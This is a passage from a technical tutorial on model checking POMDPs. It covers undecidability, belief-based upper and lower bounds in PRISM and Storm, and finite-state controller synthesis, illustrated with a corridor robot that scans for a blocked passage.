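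No algorithm can approximate the best probability of success even to within 1/3 for all POMDPs, as Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. This follows from a 1989 proof by Condon and Lipton, which, unlike the proof above, does not rely on distinguishing 0.5 from numbers just below it. The action sequence spells out a supposed run of a simple computer with two counters, and the automaton uses coin flips to check that the counter values agree from step to step. Two rare outcomes of the flips are equally likely if the values agree, whereas the outcome that signals an error is at least 2,048 times as likely as the other if they disagree. Some sequence succeeds with probability above 0.99 if the computer halts, and none succeeds with probability above 0.01 if it does not.

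The successful sequences can be extremely long. Rote estimates that the policy must repeat a run of m steps about 5 × 4^(m²) times, which is more than five quadrillion for m = 5. Undecidability also occurs in small models. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs an undecidable case with seven states, three fewer than the corridor robot has, in which only the starting distribution varies.

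The threshold question can still be answered in one direction. If the best probability exceeds p, a search through policies with longer and longer deadlines eventually finds one that proves it, but the search may run forever if the best probability is below p. Tools therefore also need upper bounds, and Fijalkow and colleagues note that those computed by PRISM and Storm have no general guarantee of convergence. Safety is easier, since algorithms can approximate the best probability of avoiding a crash forever in any POMDP.

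### Sure, almost-sure and limit-sure

Three notions of certain success come apart when the state is hidden. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define them along these lines, and variants of the robot without the 0.02 risk illustrate each one:

- A policy is **sure** if every path it allows satisfies the specification. A robot that sees the obstacle has a sure policy.
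- A policy is **almost-sure** if it satisfies the specification with probability 1. Consider the scanner from the previous section that either identifies the blocked corridor or returns no reading. Scanning until a reading arrives is almost-sure, but not sure, because an endless series of empty readings is possible and has probability 0.
- A specification is **limit-sure** if for every ε > 0 some policy satisfies it with probability at least 1 − ε. With the noisy scanner, reaching the goal is limit-sure but not almost-sure.

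In an MDP, almost-sure and limit-sure reachability coincide, because some policy always attains the maximum. In a POMDP, almost-sure reachability is EXPTIME-complete and limit-sure reachability is undecidable, according to *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025). EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and none has a polynomial-time algorithm.

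Almost-sure reachability depends only on which transitions are possible, whereas limit-sure reachability also depends on their probabilities. If the noisy scanner's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.5, the same transitions would remain possible, but the supremum would drop from 1 to 0.5.

### Requirements on infinite behaviour

An ω-regular specification is a requirement on infinite paths that a finite automaton can check. Every LTL formula expresses one. The standard form is a parity objective, in which each state has a number called its priority, and the highest priority that the path visits infinitely often must be even (some papers use the lowest). The most important special cases are Büchi and coBüchi objectives. A Büchi objective, such as G F dock, requires the path to visit certain states infinitely often. A coBüchi objective, such as F G ¬crash, requires it to visit certain states only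 finitely often.

*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) separates the question of whether any policy works from whether a finite-memory policy does. The table combines its results with earlier ones.

| Objective | Probability 1, any policy | Probability 1, finite memory | Probability above 0, any policy | Probability above 0, finite memory |
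|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| coBüchi | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Parity | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

Problems with a threshold strictly between 0 and 1 are undecidable in every row, even for finite-memory policies. Latha and colleagues show that they remain undecidable when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

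The problems in the finite-memory columns are decidable because Chatterjee and colleagues proved a bound on the memory a policy needs. If a model with |S| states and d priorities has a finite-memory policy that works, it has one with at most 2^(3d|S|) memory nodes. For ten states and two priorities this is 2^60, or about 10^18, so the bound guarantees that the search ends but does not make it practical.

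Some researchers argue that finite memory is the relevant case, since every controller that can be built has finite memory. The repeating robot has a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1, but no finite-memory policy does, so the answer to whether such a finite-memory policy exists is "no". That answer is correct, but it does not show how rare a finite-memory policy can make the crashes.

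### The belief-support MDP

Algorithms for questions about probability 1 usually keep track of the belief support, the set of states that are still possible, and drop the probabilities. After action a and observation o, a support B becomes

$$B^{a,o} = \{\, s' : \text{obs}(s') = o \text{ and } P(s,a)(s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}$$

These sets are the states of a fully observed model, the belief-support MDP. To build one for the robot, we again ignore the 0.02 risk and suppose that 1% of scans produce a clear image that identifies the blocked corridor with certainty. The other scans give the usual noisy report. L and R mean "left blocked" and "right blocked", and we leave the latest report out of the state.

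1. The initial support is {L, R}.
2. Scanning from {L, R} leads back to {L, R} after a noisy report, since either report is possible in either state. A clear image leads to {L} or {R}.
3. Entering either corridor from {L, R} leads to {goal} or {crash}.
4. Entering the right corridor from {L} leads to {goal}, as does entering the left one from {R}.

This produces five relevant supports out of the 15 non-empty sets of the four states. In the worst case, the number of supports is exponential in the number of states. To reach the goal almost surely, the robot must avoid {crash}, so it cannot enter a corridor from {L, R}. It can scan until it gets a clear image and then enter the open corridor. This takes 100 scans on average, whereas waiting for a lead of 3 takes about four scans and succeeds with probability above 0.99. The almost-sure policy ignores noisy reports because they never rule out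 a state.

Without clear images, every scan from {L, R} leads back to {L, R}, and the construction correctly finds no almost-sure policy. However, it cannot establish that the goal is limit-sure.

The belief-support MDP needs positive transition probabilities, and the usual choice is to make all successors equally likely. This can give a wrong answer. Suppose that each scan also has a 1% chance of breaking the camera unnoticed, after which it produces only noisy reports. A clear image then eventually arrives with probability 1/2. In the belief-support MDP, however, a working camera always remains possible, so each scan has the same positive chance of producing a clear image, and one eventually arrives with probability 1. The real chance per scan shrinks with every noisy report, because the camera is increasingly likely to have broken.

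The remedy is to track the actual state alongside the support, and to require that the goal stay reachable from every state in the support by actions that are safe for the whole support. The broken camera example correctly fails this requirement.

Policies that depend only on the support are enough for almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives. They are also enough to avoid a crash with probability 1, since the policy only has to avoid supports that contain a crash state. For coBüchi objectives, Chatterjee and colleagues found POMDPs in which a finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 1 but no policy that depends only on the support does.

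### Models that reveal their state

The construction goes wrong on the broken camera because uncertainty builds up without limit. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies two conditions that prevent this. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the observations reveal the exact state infinitely often with probability 1. It is strongly revealing if every possible transition has some chance of producing an observation that identifies the new state.

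The robot with clear images is strongly revealing if it starts from the 50–50 belief. The original robot, with its 0.02 risk, is only weakly revealing. Under every policy, it ends at the goal, in a crash or with the mission over, and all three outcomes are visible and permanent. However, a scan that leaves the mission running never identifies the blocked corridor.

Belly and colleagues proved that, for strongly revealing POMDPs and any parity objective, the belief-support MDP can be used to decide whether some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. Each support is given the highest priority among its states. The same method works for weakly revealing POMDPs when the priorities are 0, 1 and 2. The problem is EXPTIME-complete in both cases, but it is undecidable for weakly revealing POMDPs with priorities 1, 2 and 3.

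The repeating robot shows how the belief-support MDP can give the wrong answer. Crashes have priority 3, the goal has priority 2 and everything else has priority 1. Each scan has a small chance of triggering a visible restart, which makes the model weakly revealing. The policy that keeps raising the lead it requires before entering still succeeds with probability 1. In the belief-support MDP, however, entering from {L, R} always carries the same risk, so any policy that keeps entering crashes infinitely often. The undecidability proof replaces the scanner with an arbitrary probabilistic automaton. An almost-sure policy then exists exactly when the automaton accepts some words with probability arbitrarily close to 1, which is undecidable.

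The results also give a test for POMDPs that never reveal the state. If adding a small chance of revealing the state at each step produces a model with no almost-sure policy, then the original has none either. The converse does not hold, since adding clear images to the noisy scanner changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The test takes exponential time, but it rules out more cases than checking the underlying MDP.

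Asadi and colleagues extended the strongly revealing case from probability 1 to arbitrary probabilities. They proved that an optimal policy always exists, that limit-sure and almost-sure winning coincide, and that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best probability for any parity objective. This probability equals the best probability of reaching a state that is known with certainty and from which an almost-sure policy exists. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) covers long-run averages, for which approximation is EXPTIME-complete.

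Fijalkow and colleagues obtained a similar result for reachability without requiring revelations. They call a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Their algorithm approximates the maximum reachability probability to any precision for every such model. The corridor robot's model is posterior-deterministic if the robot starts from the 50–50 belief, because the obstacle never moves. The algorithm therefore decides the threshold question for the robot unless the maximum equals the threshold exactly. The model is not posterior-deterministic if the robot's wheels may slip unnoticed between two cells that look alike.

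The proof relies on the support never growing in such a model. While the policy stays in a loop of supports, either the observations let it learn the hidden part of the state with growing confidence, or only finitely many beliefs can occur. The noisy scanner without the risk is an example of the first case. If its accuracy were 0.5, it would be an example of the second, because the belief would stay at 0.5 forever.

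### LTL when the labels are hidden

Taking the product of an MDP with an automaton for an LTL formula turns the formula into a reachability problem. The same product works for a POMDP if the labels are observable, as PRISM requires, because the policy can then track the automaton's state. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) dropped this requirement in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their product, the automaton's state is hidden too, so the belief is a distribution over pairs of a system state and an automaton state.

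Suppose a robot must satisfy F (a ∧ F b), where a holds in a storeroom and b at a delivery point. It enters one of two rooms that look alike, and believes with probability 0.85 that it is in the storeroom. When it returns to the hallway, it knows its location but not its progress on the task. Its belief assigns probability 0.85 to (hallway, "a seen, waiting for b") and 0.15 to (hallway, "a not yet seen"). The policy must decide whether to deliver or to visit the other room first.

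When a finite part of the path is enough to satisfy the formula, as it is here, the product reduces the problem exactly to reachability. Bouton and colleagues claim the same for all LTL formulas. They compute end components as if the state were visible, and treat reaching an accepting one as success. Their claim cannot be right in general. Finding these components takes polynomial time and almost-sure reachability is decidable, so almost-sure coBüchi would also be decidable, but it is known to be undecidable.

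A robot with no scanner is a counterexample. It must reach the goal infinitely often (G F goal), the obstacle moves to a random corridor after each success, and a crash is final. If the robot could see the obstacle, it could keep reaching the goal forever, so its starting state lies in an accepting end component and the method returns probability 1. Without a scanner, it has to guess a corridor each time, so it eventually crashes with probability 1.

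The probability of reaching an accepting end component is still an upper bound on the probability of satisfying the formula, because any path that satisfies the formula ends up in one with probability 1. The bound is exact when the policy can keep satisfying the formula without seeing the state. That holds in most of the experiments, whose tasks involve reaching places and avoiding hazards. In the largest experiment, a rover had to collect a good rock, avoid bad ones and reach an exit, in a model with 12,545 states. The point-based solver SARSOP took 87 seconds to place the best probability between 0.979 and 0.980. On a drone task with only 2,402 states, it ran out of memory after three and a half hours with a gap of 0.019 between its bounds. The drone's belief spreads over many possible positions of a moving ground agent, whereas the rover is uncertain only about the rocks.

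## Bounding the best achievable probability with beliefs

Because no algorithm can approximate the best probability of success for every POMDP, model checkers compute a lower bound that some policy achieves and an upper bound that no policy exceeds. For P≥0.85 [¬crash U goal], a lower bound of at least 0.85 means a suitable policy exists, and an upper bound below 0.85 means none does. If 0.85 lies between the bounds, the model checker has to tighten them, and it may never reach an answer.

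Planning software for POMDPs usually avoids the difficulty by discounting, which gives less weight to later events. Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020) point out in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* that discounting underestimates the probability of a late failure, which makes it unsuitable for some safety analyses. The methods below do not discount.

The corridor robot is a useful test because its best achievable probability is known to be 0.919. The robot achieves it by scanning until it has received two more reports of one corridor than of the other.

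### The belief MDP

Because the belief can replace the whole history, a POMDP is equivalent to a fully observed MDP whose states are beliefs. In this belief MDP, taking action a in belief b and observing o leads to the updated belief b^{a,o}. The probability of this transition is the probability of observing o, which is the denominator in the earlier belief-update formula. The best probability of reaching the target is the same in both models.

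For the robot, let b stand for the probability that the left corridor is blocked. Entering the right corridor then reaches the goal with probability b, and entering the left one with probability 1 − b. Scanning has these results:

| Current belief | Scan agrees with it | Scan disagrees with it | Mission over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 or 0.15, with probability 0.49 each | | 0.02 |
| 0.85 | 0.970, with probability 0.7301 | 0.5, with probability 0.2499 | 0.02 |

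Further agreeing reports lead to beliefs of 0.995, 0.999 and so on, so the belief MDP has infinitely many states and the robot's tool cannot build it and run value iteration. In some POMDPs, such as those without cycles, only finitely many beliefs can arise, and an ordinary MDP algorithm finds the answer. Bork and colleagues found such models quite often among their benchmarks.

### Why the value function is convex

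Write V(b) for the best probability of success from belief b. Any fixed plan for reacting to observations has some probability of success from each hidden state, and its probability of success from b is the average of these numbers, weighted by b. On a graph with b on the horizontal axis, each plan for the robot is therefore a straight line:

- "Enter right" gives b, and "enter left" gives 1 − b.
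- "Scan once and enter the corridor reported open" gives 0.833 for every b, since the scanner is equally accurate on both sides.
- "Count one earlier report of 'left' and scan until the lead is two" succeeds with probability 0.968 if the left corridor is blocked and 0.765 if the right one is. Its line is 0.968b + 0.765(1 − b), which is 0.938 at b = 0.85.

The best plan at each belief is the one whose line is highest there, so V is the upper edge of all the lines. This edge can only bend upwards, which makes V convex. A straight segment between two points on its graph therefore never lies below the graph.

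Convexity also implies that information can't lower the best achievable probability. Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.85 that the left corridor is blocked, then receives a signal that raises this belief to 1 with probability 0.7 and lowers it to 0.5 with probability 0.3. Its average belief is still 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, but its best achievable probability rises from 0.938 to an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.919 = 0.976.

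When the policy minimises a probability or a cost, V is the lower edge of the lines and is concave. Everything that follows then applies with the two bounds swapped.

### An upper bound from a grid

The grid method, which goes back to Lovejoy (1991), uses this overestimate deliberately. It keeps a finite set of grid beliefs g₁, …, gₖ and writes any other belief as a weighted average of nearby ones, b = Σ δᵢgᵢ. Convexity gives

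$$V(b) \le \sum_i \delta_i V(g_i)$$

The method replaces each move to b in the belief MDP with a move to gᵢ with probability δᵢ, as in the lottery. This gives a finite MDP whose value is at least as high as the true value.

Take the grid 0, 0.5 and 1 for the robot. Both ends have the value 1, because a robot that knows where the obstacle is enters the open corridor. Let u be the value at 0.5. A scan leads to 0.85 or, symmetrically, to 0.15, and either one becomes a lottery worth 0.7 + 0.3u. So

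u = 0.98 × (0.7 + 0.3u), which gives u = 0.686/0.706 = 0.972.

Adding 0.15 and 0.85 to the grid removes the error after the first scan. Let w be the value at 0.85, so that u = 0.98w. A second agreeing report leads to 0.970, which lies between 0.85 and 1 and becomes a lottery with weights 0.201 and 0.799. A disagreeing report leads to 0.5, which is on the grid. So

w = 0.7301 × (0.799 + 0.201w) + 0.2499 × 0.98w = 0.583 + 0.392w,

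which gives w = 0.959 and u = 0.940. Now the bound is low enough to prove that no policy satisfies P≥0.95, which the first grid could not show.

It matters where the grid beliefs lie. Norman and colleagues use a uniform grid in PRISM. At resolution M it contains every belief whose probabilities are multiples of 1/M. For the robot, the same calculation gives:

| Grid | Number of beliefs | Upper bound |
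|---|---|---|
| Uniform, resolution 2 | 3 | 0.972 |
| Uniform, resolution 3 | 4 | 0.964 |
| Uniform, resolution 4 | 5 | 0.957 |
| Uniform, resolution 5 | 6 | 0.951 |
| 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85, 1 | 5 | 0.940 |

A uniform grid would need resolution 20 to contain 0.15 and 0.85. This would take little computation because the robot has only two states to tell apart. With n states that look alike, however, a uniform grid of resolution M has one point for each way to divide M equal units of probability among them. At resolution 10, this is 92,378 points for ten states and about 20 million for twenty.

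### PRISM's lower bound

PRISM gets its lower bound from the same computation. It steps through the beliefs that arise, picks the action that looks best under the grid values, and records the choices as a finite-memory policy. It then builds and solves the Markov chain that this policy induces. The policy may be poor because the grid values were too high, but its probability of success is still a valid lower bound.

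This recipe makes the robot slightly too cautious. After two agreeing reports, entering succeeds with probability 0.970. Under the coarsest grid, another scan looks better, at 0.978, because every lottery gives the robot information it would not really have. The extracted policy therefore waits for a lead of three and succeeds with probability 0.914, which is the lower bound. The upper bound is 0.972. With the five-point grid that includes 0.85, a third scan still looks slightly better, at 0.972, so the policy stays the same and only the upper bound changes.

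Norman and colleagues observed this pattern on a maze, with one bound reaching the right value quickly and the other slowly. For the 11-location maze described earlier, a grid of 19 points already gives the exact minimum expected number of moves, 4.3. They then added one location to the end of each of its three corridors and again sought the minimum. Because the task is minimisation, the grid gives the lower bound and the policy gives the upper one.

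| Resolution | Grid points | Bounds on the expected number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.3846 to ∞ |
| 3 | 74 | 4.8718 to 5.3077 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.8846 to 5.3077 |
| 5 | 283 | 5.0708 to 5.3077 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.3077 to 5.3077 |

The infinite bound arises because the first policy has some chance of never reaching the target. The policy is optimal from resolution 3 onwards, but proving this takes three more refinements.

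Norman and colleagues warn that the size of the gap cannot be known in advance and that a finer grid sometimes gives a worse bound. They also cite a proof that the bounds converge as the resolution grows, and extend it to reachability. That cannot be true of every POMDP, because combining converging upper bounds with a search through longer and longer policies would approximate the best probability for all of them, which no algorithm can do. The interpolation error in a single step does shrink as the grid becomes finer, but the errors can accumulate over an unlimited number of steps. The robot avoids this problem because every scan has a 0.02 chance of ending the mission, so it can make at most 50 scans on average.

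### Storm's variable grid

Bork and colleagues changed the method in three ways for Storm. Their version builds the finite MDP from the initial belief outwards, so it never creates grid points that the system cannot reach. It has a separate resolution for each observation, which puts fine grids only where they are needed. And it can stop exploring at a belief and use a simple upper bound there:

$$V(b) \le \sum_s b(s)\, V_{MDP}(s)$$

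where V_MDP(s) is the best probability when the state is visible. Storm computes these values once, on the underlying MDP.

Storm then refines the bounds by repeating the analysis. In each round, it may explore beliefs where it stopped before, raise the grid resolution for observations whose beliefs lie far from their nearest grid points, or recompute the lotteries of old beliefs on the new grid. It focuses on beliefs that a nearly optimal policy from the previous round would reach and whose lower and upper bounds are still far apart.

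For the robot, stopping early works better than the grid. V_MDP is 1, since a robot that sees the obstacle always succeeds. If Storm explored every belief up to a lead of one and assigned the value 1 to a lead of two, the bound would be 0.948. With one more level, it assigns 1 to a lead of three. Even under this optimistic assumption, another scan at a lead of two has a value of only 0.9695, compared with 0.9698 for entering. The optimistic value therefore does not affect the upper bound, which is exactly 0.919.

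This depends on the risk of scanning. Bork and colleagues note that stopping early has limited use on its own. It gives no useful bound where the visible-state value is 1 almost everywhere, and where beliefs converge slowly, exploration can continue for a long time without improving the bound. They therefore combine it with a grid.

### Lower bounds from unfolding and cut-offs

A lower bound needs a different construction, because averaging the values of nearby beliefs overestimates. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, unfold the belief MDP from the initial belief and cut it off at some frontier. To each frontier belief they assign the value that a fixed policy achieves there. For a policy σ that succeeds from state s with probability U^σ(s), this is

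$$\sum_s b(s)\, U^{\sigma}(s) \le V(b)$$

Even a poor policy gives a valid lower bound, since no policy does better than the best one. The bound also takes little compute because the tool solves only one Markov chain to find U^σ and then takes a weighted average at each frontier belief. A standard MDP algorithm finds the best policy for the unfolded part.

The robot shows how much the frontier policy matters.

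1. **Cut off after one scan.** The belief is 0.85 or 0.15, and the frontier policy enters the corridor that the scan reported open. It succeeds with probability 0.85, so the lower bound is 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833.
2. **Cut off after two scans, and guess if they disagree.** Two agreeing reports are worth 0.970 and a tie is worth 0.5. From belief 0.85, the second scan is worth 0.7301 × 0.970 + 0.2499 × 0.5 = 0.833. Entering at once is better, so the bound stays at 0.833.
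3. **Cut off after two scans, with a better policy for ties.** If the reports disagree, the robot scans once more and trusts the result, which succeeds with probability 0.833. The second scan is now worth 0.7301 × 0.970 + 0.2499 × 0.833 = 0.916, and the bound rises to 0.98 × 0.916 = 0.898.

The third calculation proves that the robot can satisfy P≥0.85 by describing a policy that does so. Together with the five-point grid, it places the best probability between 0.898 and 0.940. If Storm also unfolded the tie, a further scan would lead back to the beliefs 0.85 and 0.15, which it has already explored, and the lower bound would rise to 0.919.

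### Belief clipping

Cut-offs work poorly when a belief approaches a limit that it never reaches. An example from Bork and colleagues amounts to a hidden switch that turns on with probability 1/2 at each step while the agent waits. The agent has one attempt, which succeeds only if the switch is on. After two steps the belief is 1/4 "off" and 3/4 "on", and each further step halves the probability of "off". The supremum of the success probability is 1, but unfolding produces a new belief at every step.

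Belief clipping replaces the belief b by a nearby belief b̃. It removes some probability δ(s) from each state, Δ in total, and rescales the rest so that it sums to 1. Then

$$V(b) \ge (1-\Delta)\,V(\tilde b) + \sum_s \delta(s)\, L(s)$$

where L(s) is the lowest value that any policy can have from s when the state is visible. In the example, removing the 1/4 on "off" leaves certainty that the switch is on. The bound is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75, which is what an immediate attempt achieves. After ten steps the clipped part is below 0.001.

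Storm finds the b̃ with the smallest Δ by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. It solves one for each frontier belief, which takes most of the time. In the robot example, clipping 0.970 to 1 gives a value of 0.970, no better than entering.

Bork and colleagues concluded that clipping generally does not improve on cut-offs alone, but the Rocks benchmark was an exception. In this benchmark, a robot with noisy sensors must collect valuable rocks at minimum expected cost. Cut-offs alone gave a policy with a cost of 38, while clipping at resolution 4 reduced the cost to 20, which equals the lower bound.

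### What the tools achieve

Bork and colleagues ran Storm on the same benchmarks in their two papers, with time limits of one or two hours. The table shows the best bounds they report for a maximum probability and the value when the state is visible.

| Model | States | Observations | Lower bound | Upper bound | State visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-avoid | 17 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Drone, version 4-1 | 1,226 | 384 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
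| Drone, version 4-2 | 1,226 | 761 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Refuel, size 6 | 208 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Refuel, size 8 | 470 | 66 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Crypt, size 6 | about 70,000 | 6,678 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

The last column shows why an analysis that assumes visible states is not enough. In the refuelling model, a vehicle with uncertain movement cannot see its own position and must reach a target before it runs out of energy. With visible states it almost always succeeds, but in the larger version of the model no policy succeeds more than 51% of the time without visible states.

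The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The 17-state grid model needed a million unfolded beliefs for the lower bound and a belief grid of two million points for the upper bound. Crypt has thousands of times as many states, but only about 20,000 reachable beliefs, and Storm found the exact probability in 8.5 seconds by building them all. A belief grid of resolution 12 took 155 seconds on Crypt and gave only an upper bound of 0.84. A tool should therefore check whether the belief MDP is finite before approximating.

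Storm was also much faster than PRISM. On the smaller refuelling model, PRISM took 4,625 seconds to place the probability between 0.67 and 0.72, whereas Storm's cut-offs gave 0.67 in under a second.

*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, the report of a 2023 tool comparison, tested how far each tool could get with 32 GB of memory and one hour. PRISM analysed a grid world of length 4 in which the robot slips with probability 0.3, a model with only 17 states. Its bounds generally improved with the resolution, though resolution 3 did unusually well, and above resolution 11 it ran out of time or memory. Storm analysed the refuelling model at size 10 and ran out of memory above resolution 5 when computing the upper bound. Its lower bound improved quickly at first as it unfolded more beliefs and then levelled off, while the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number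 of beliefs. These results can't be used to rank the tools, because the models were different and both tools ran with default settings, which the report says usually leave room for improvement.

The levelling off suggests that after a certain point the frontier policy limits the lower bound more than the depth does, as it did for the robot. *Search and Explore* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2023) therefore takes the frontier policy from PAYNT, a tool that searches directly for small finite-state controllers. The controllers that Storm then finds guide PAYNT's next search. On a model designed to be hard for both tools, Storm alone found a policy that needs 18,870 steps on average to reach the target. A frontier policy from PAYNT reduced this to 6,471 steps, and alternating between the two tools led to the optimum of 4,805. Across the paper's benchmarks, the combination improved the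 value of the controllers by up to 40% and needed about a quarter of the memory of unfolding alone.

A large model can also be easy to solve. The version of Orchard in which Volk and colleagues hid the trees has 22,469 states but only 546 observations, and Storm returned 0.63135 for both bounds. The players can keep count, so every reachable belief puts all its probability on one state, and the belief MDP is no larger than the original model.

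In the variant with stolen fruit, Storm's bounds again coincide, at 0.65986 (compared with 0.66574 when the trees are visible), but computing them takes significantly longer. The belief here depends only on how many pieces the players have picked from each tree and which trees are empty, so the number of beliefs is still finite, unlike for the corridor robot, which has ten states but infinitely many beliefs.

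## Finding and checking finite-state controllers

Storm's belief exploration produces a policy along with its lower bound, but that policy may need a memory entry for every explored belief. Another way to get a lower bound is to fix a small amount of memory and search for the best policy that fits in it. Each candidate policy is easy to check, but the search is hard because there are so many of them.

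### From controller to Markov chain

A finite-state controller is a tuple F = (N, n₀, γ, δ) with a finite set N of memory nodes and an initial node n₀. In node n with observation o, the controller takes the action γ(n, o) and moves to the node δ(n, o). A randomised controller draws the action, the next node or both from probability distributions. A controller with a single node has no memory, so its choice of action depends only on the latest observation.

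Running F on a POMDP produces a Markov chain whose states are pairs (s, n) of a system state and a memory node:

$$P^F(s,n)(s',n') = \begin{cases} P(s,\gamma(n,\text{obs}(s)))(s') & \text{if } n' = \delta(n,\text{obs}(s)) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This chain has at most |S| × |N| states and no remaining choices. The controller receives only observations, but the model checker works on pairs of state and controller node, so hidden states do not complicate the check. If the transition probabilities are exact, the model checker computes the probability of reaching the goal by solving a system of linear equations, in time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller.

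The same goes for LTL, where the problem is undecidable in general when the policy is not yet fixed. As with an MDP, the tool builds the product with a deterministic automaton for the formula. In a chain, the end components are the bottom strongly connected components, which are sets of states that a run cannot leave and whose states can all reach one another. The probability of satisfying the formula is the probability of reaching an accepting bottom component. The labels may be hidden from the controller, because the tool, not the controller, tracks the automaton's state.

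The end-component method of Bouton and colleagues wrongly returns probability 1 for the robot that has no scanner and must reach the goal infinitely often. If the robot's controller always enters the left corridor, the only bottom component of the chain is the crash state, so the check correctly returns 0.

### One, two and three nodes for the corridor robot

The robot's observation includes the latest report, so a one-node controller can implement the policy that scans once and acts on the report. This policy succeeds with probability 0.833, so it does not satisfy P≥0.85 [¬crash U goal].

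Three nodes are enough to wait until one side leads by two reports. The node records the lead before the latest report:

| Node | Latest report "left" | Latest report "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Even | scan, go to "left ahead" | scan, go to "right ahead" |
| Left ahead | enter right | scan, go to "even" |
| Right ahead | scan, go to "even" | enter left |

The chain has 18 reachable states if goal, crash and mission over each count once. Its equations reduce to one. Starting from "even", the robot survives two scans with probability 0.98² = 0.9604. Both reports are then correct with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, and they disagree with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, which takes the controller back to "even". So

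v = 0.9604 × (0.7225 + 0.255v), which gives v = 0.9604 × 0.7225 / (1 − 0.9604 × 0.255) = 0.919.

This equals the best probability that any policy achieves, so more memory cannot help.

Two nodes already pass the threshold. The best deterministic two-node controller enters the right corridor as soon as "left" leads by one, but enters the left corridor only when "right" leads by two. Because the chain is fixed, the tool can check further formulas on it, such as the limit on crashes P≤0.05 [F crash]:

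| Nodes | Goal | Crash | Mission over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.147 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.919 | 0.029 | 0.052 |

Only the three-node controller satisfies both formulas.

### Treating the controller's choices as unknowns

Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, leave the controller's probabilities as unknowns instead of trying controllers one by one. The product is then a parametric Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are formulas in those unknowns. States with the same observation share the same unknowns, which encodes partial observability. Junges and colleagues proved that filling in the unknowns gives exactly the chains that randomised controllers with k nodes induce, so one can find a controller by searching for suitable values for the unknowns.

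Suppose the robot has one node and, after each report, enters the corridor reported open with probability p and otherwise scans again. Its probability of success satisfies v = 0.833p + 0.98(1 − p)v, so

$$v = \frac{0.833\,p}{0.02 + 0.98\,p}$$

This grows with p and peaks at 0.833 when p = 1, so randomising in this way does not rescue the one-node controller.

Larger models rarely give such a readable formula. For a network model with 2,729 states, Junges and colleagues obtained functions with roughly a million terms for one-node controllers. They therefore also searched for good values numerically, using particle swarm optimisation and a method based on convex optimisation. The table shows how long these methods took, with a limit of 1,800 seconds, to find a controller for a slippery grid with 17 states that succeeds with probability above 0.929, which is close to the best possible.

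| Nodes | Unknowns | Particle swarm | Convex optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | timeout | timeout |
| 2 | 15 | 4 s | timeout |
| 4 | 63 | 76 s | 767 s |
| 8 | 255 | timeout | timeout |

Any two-node controller can be written as an eight-node controller with six unused nodes, so solutions certainly exist in the last row. The search fails to find them because the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of nodes. The number of states mattered much less in these experiments.

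The same encoding can prove that no good controller of a given size exists. Parameter lifting lets the unknowns take different values in different states, which turns the problem into an MDP and gives an upper bound on what any controller of that size can achieve. On the slippery grid, proving that no one-node controller exceeds 0.94 took five seconds. Results for larger controllers were mixed. A proof for eight nodes on a small loading problem took a second, but an attempted proof for two nodes on a maze timed out.

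### PAYNT and families of controllers

PAYNT considers only deterministic controllers, of which there are finitely many for each size. The robot has a choice of action at only three observations: no report yet, report "left" and report "right". With three actions at each, there are 27 one-node controllers, 46,656 with two nodes and about 387 million with three. Finding the best deterministic controller of a fixed size is NP-complete. For randomised controllers, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

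Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022), in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, describe how PAYNT avoids checking them all. It merges a whole family of controllers into one MDP, in which every pair of state and node may choose its own action from those the family allows. The maximum for this MDP is at least as high as the value of every controller in the family. If it falls below the threshold, PAYNT discards the family. If the MDP's best policy happens to choose alike in states that look alike, it is itself a controller. Otherwise PAYNT splits the family at an observation where the policy's choices conflict. On the robot's one-node controllers and the threshold 0.85, this can go as follows:

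1. The MDP for all 27 controllers has value 1, because its policy enters whichever corridor is open. The conflict is at "no report yet".
2. Splitting there gives three families of nine. Those that enter a corridor at once have value 0.5, so PAYNT discards them. The family that scans has value 0.98.
3. Splitting this family at report "left" gives 0.91 for entering the right corridor, 0.93 for scanning again and 0.56 for entering the left one. PAYNT discards the last.
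4. Splitting the other two at report "right" leaves six single controllers, the best of which has value 0.833.

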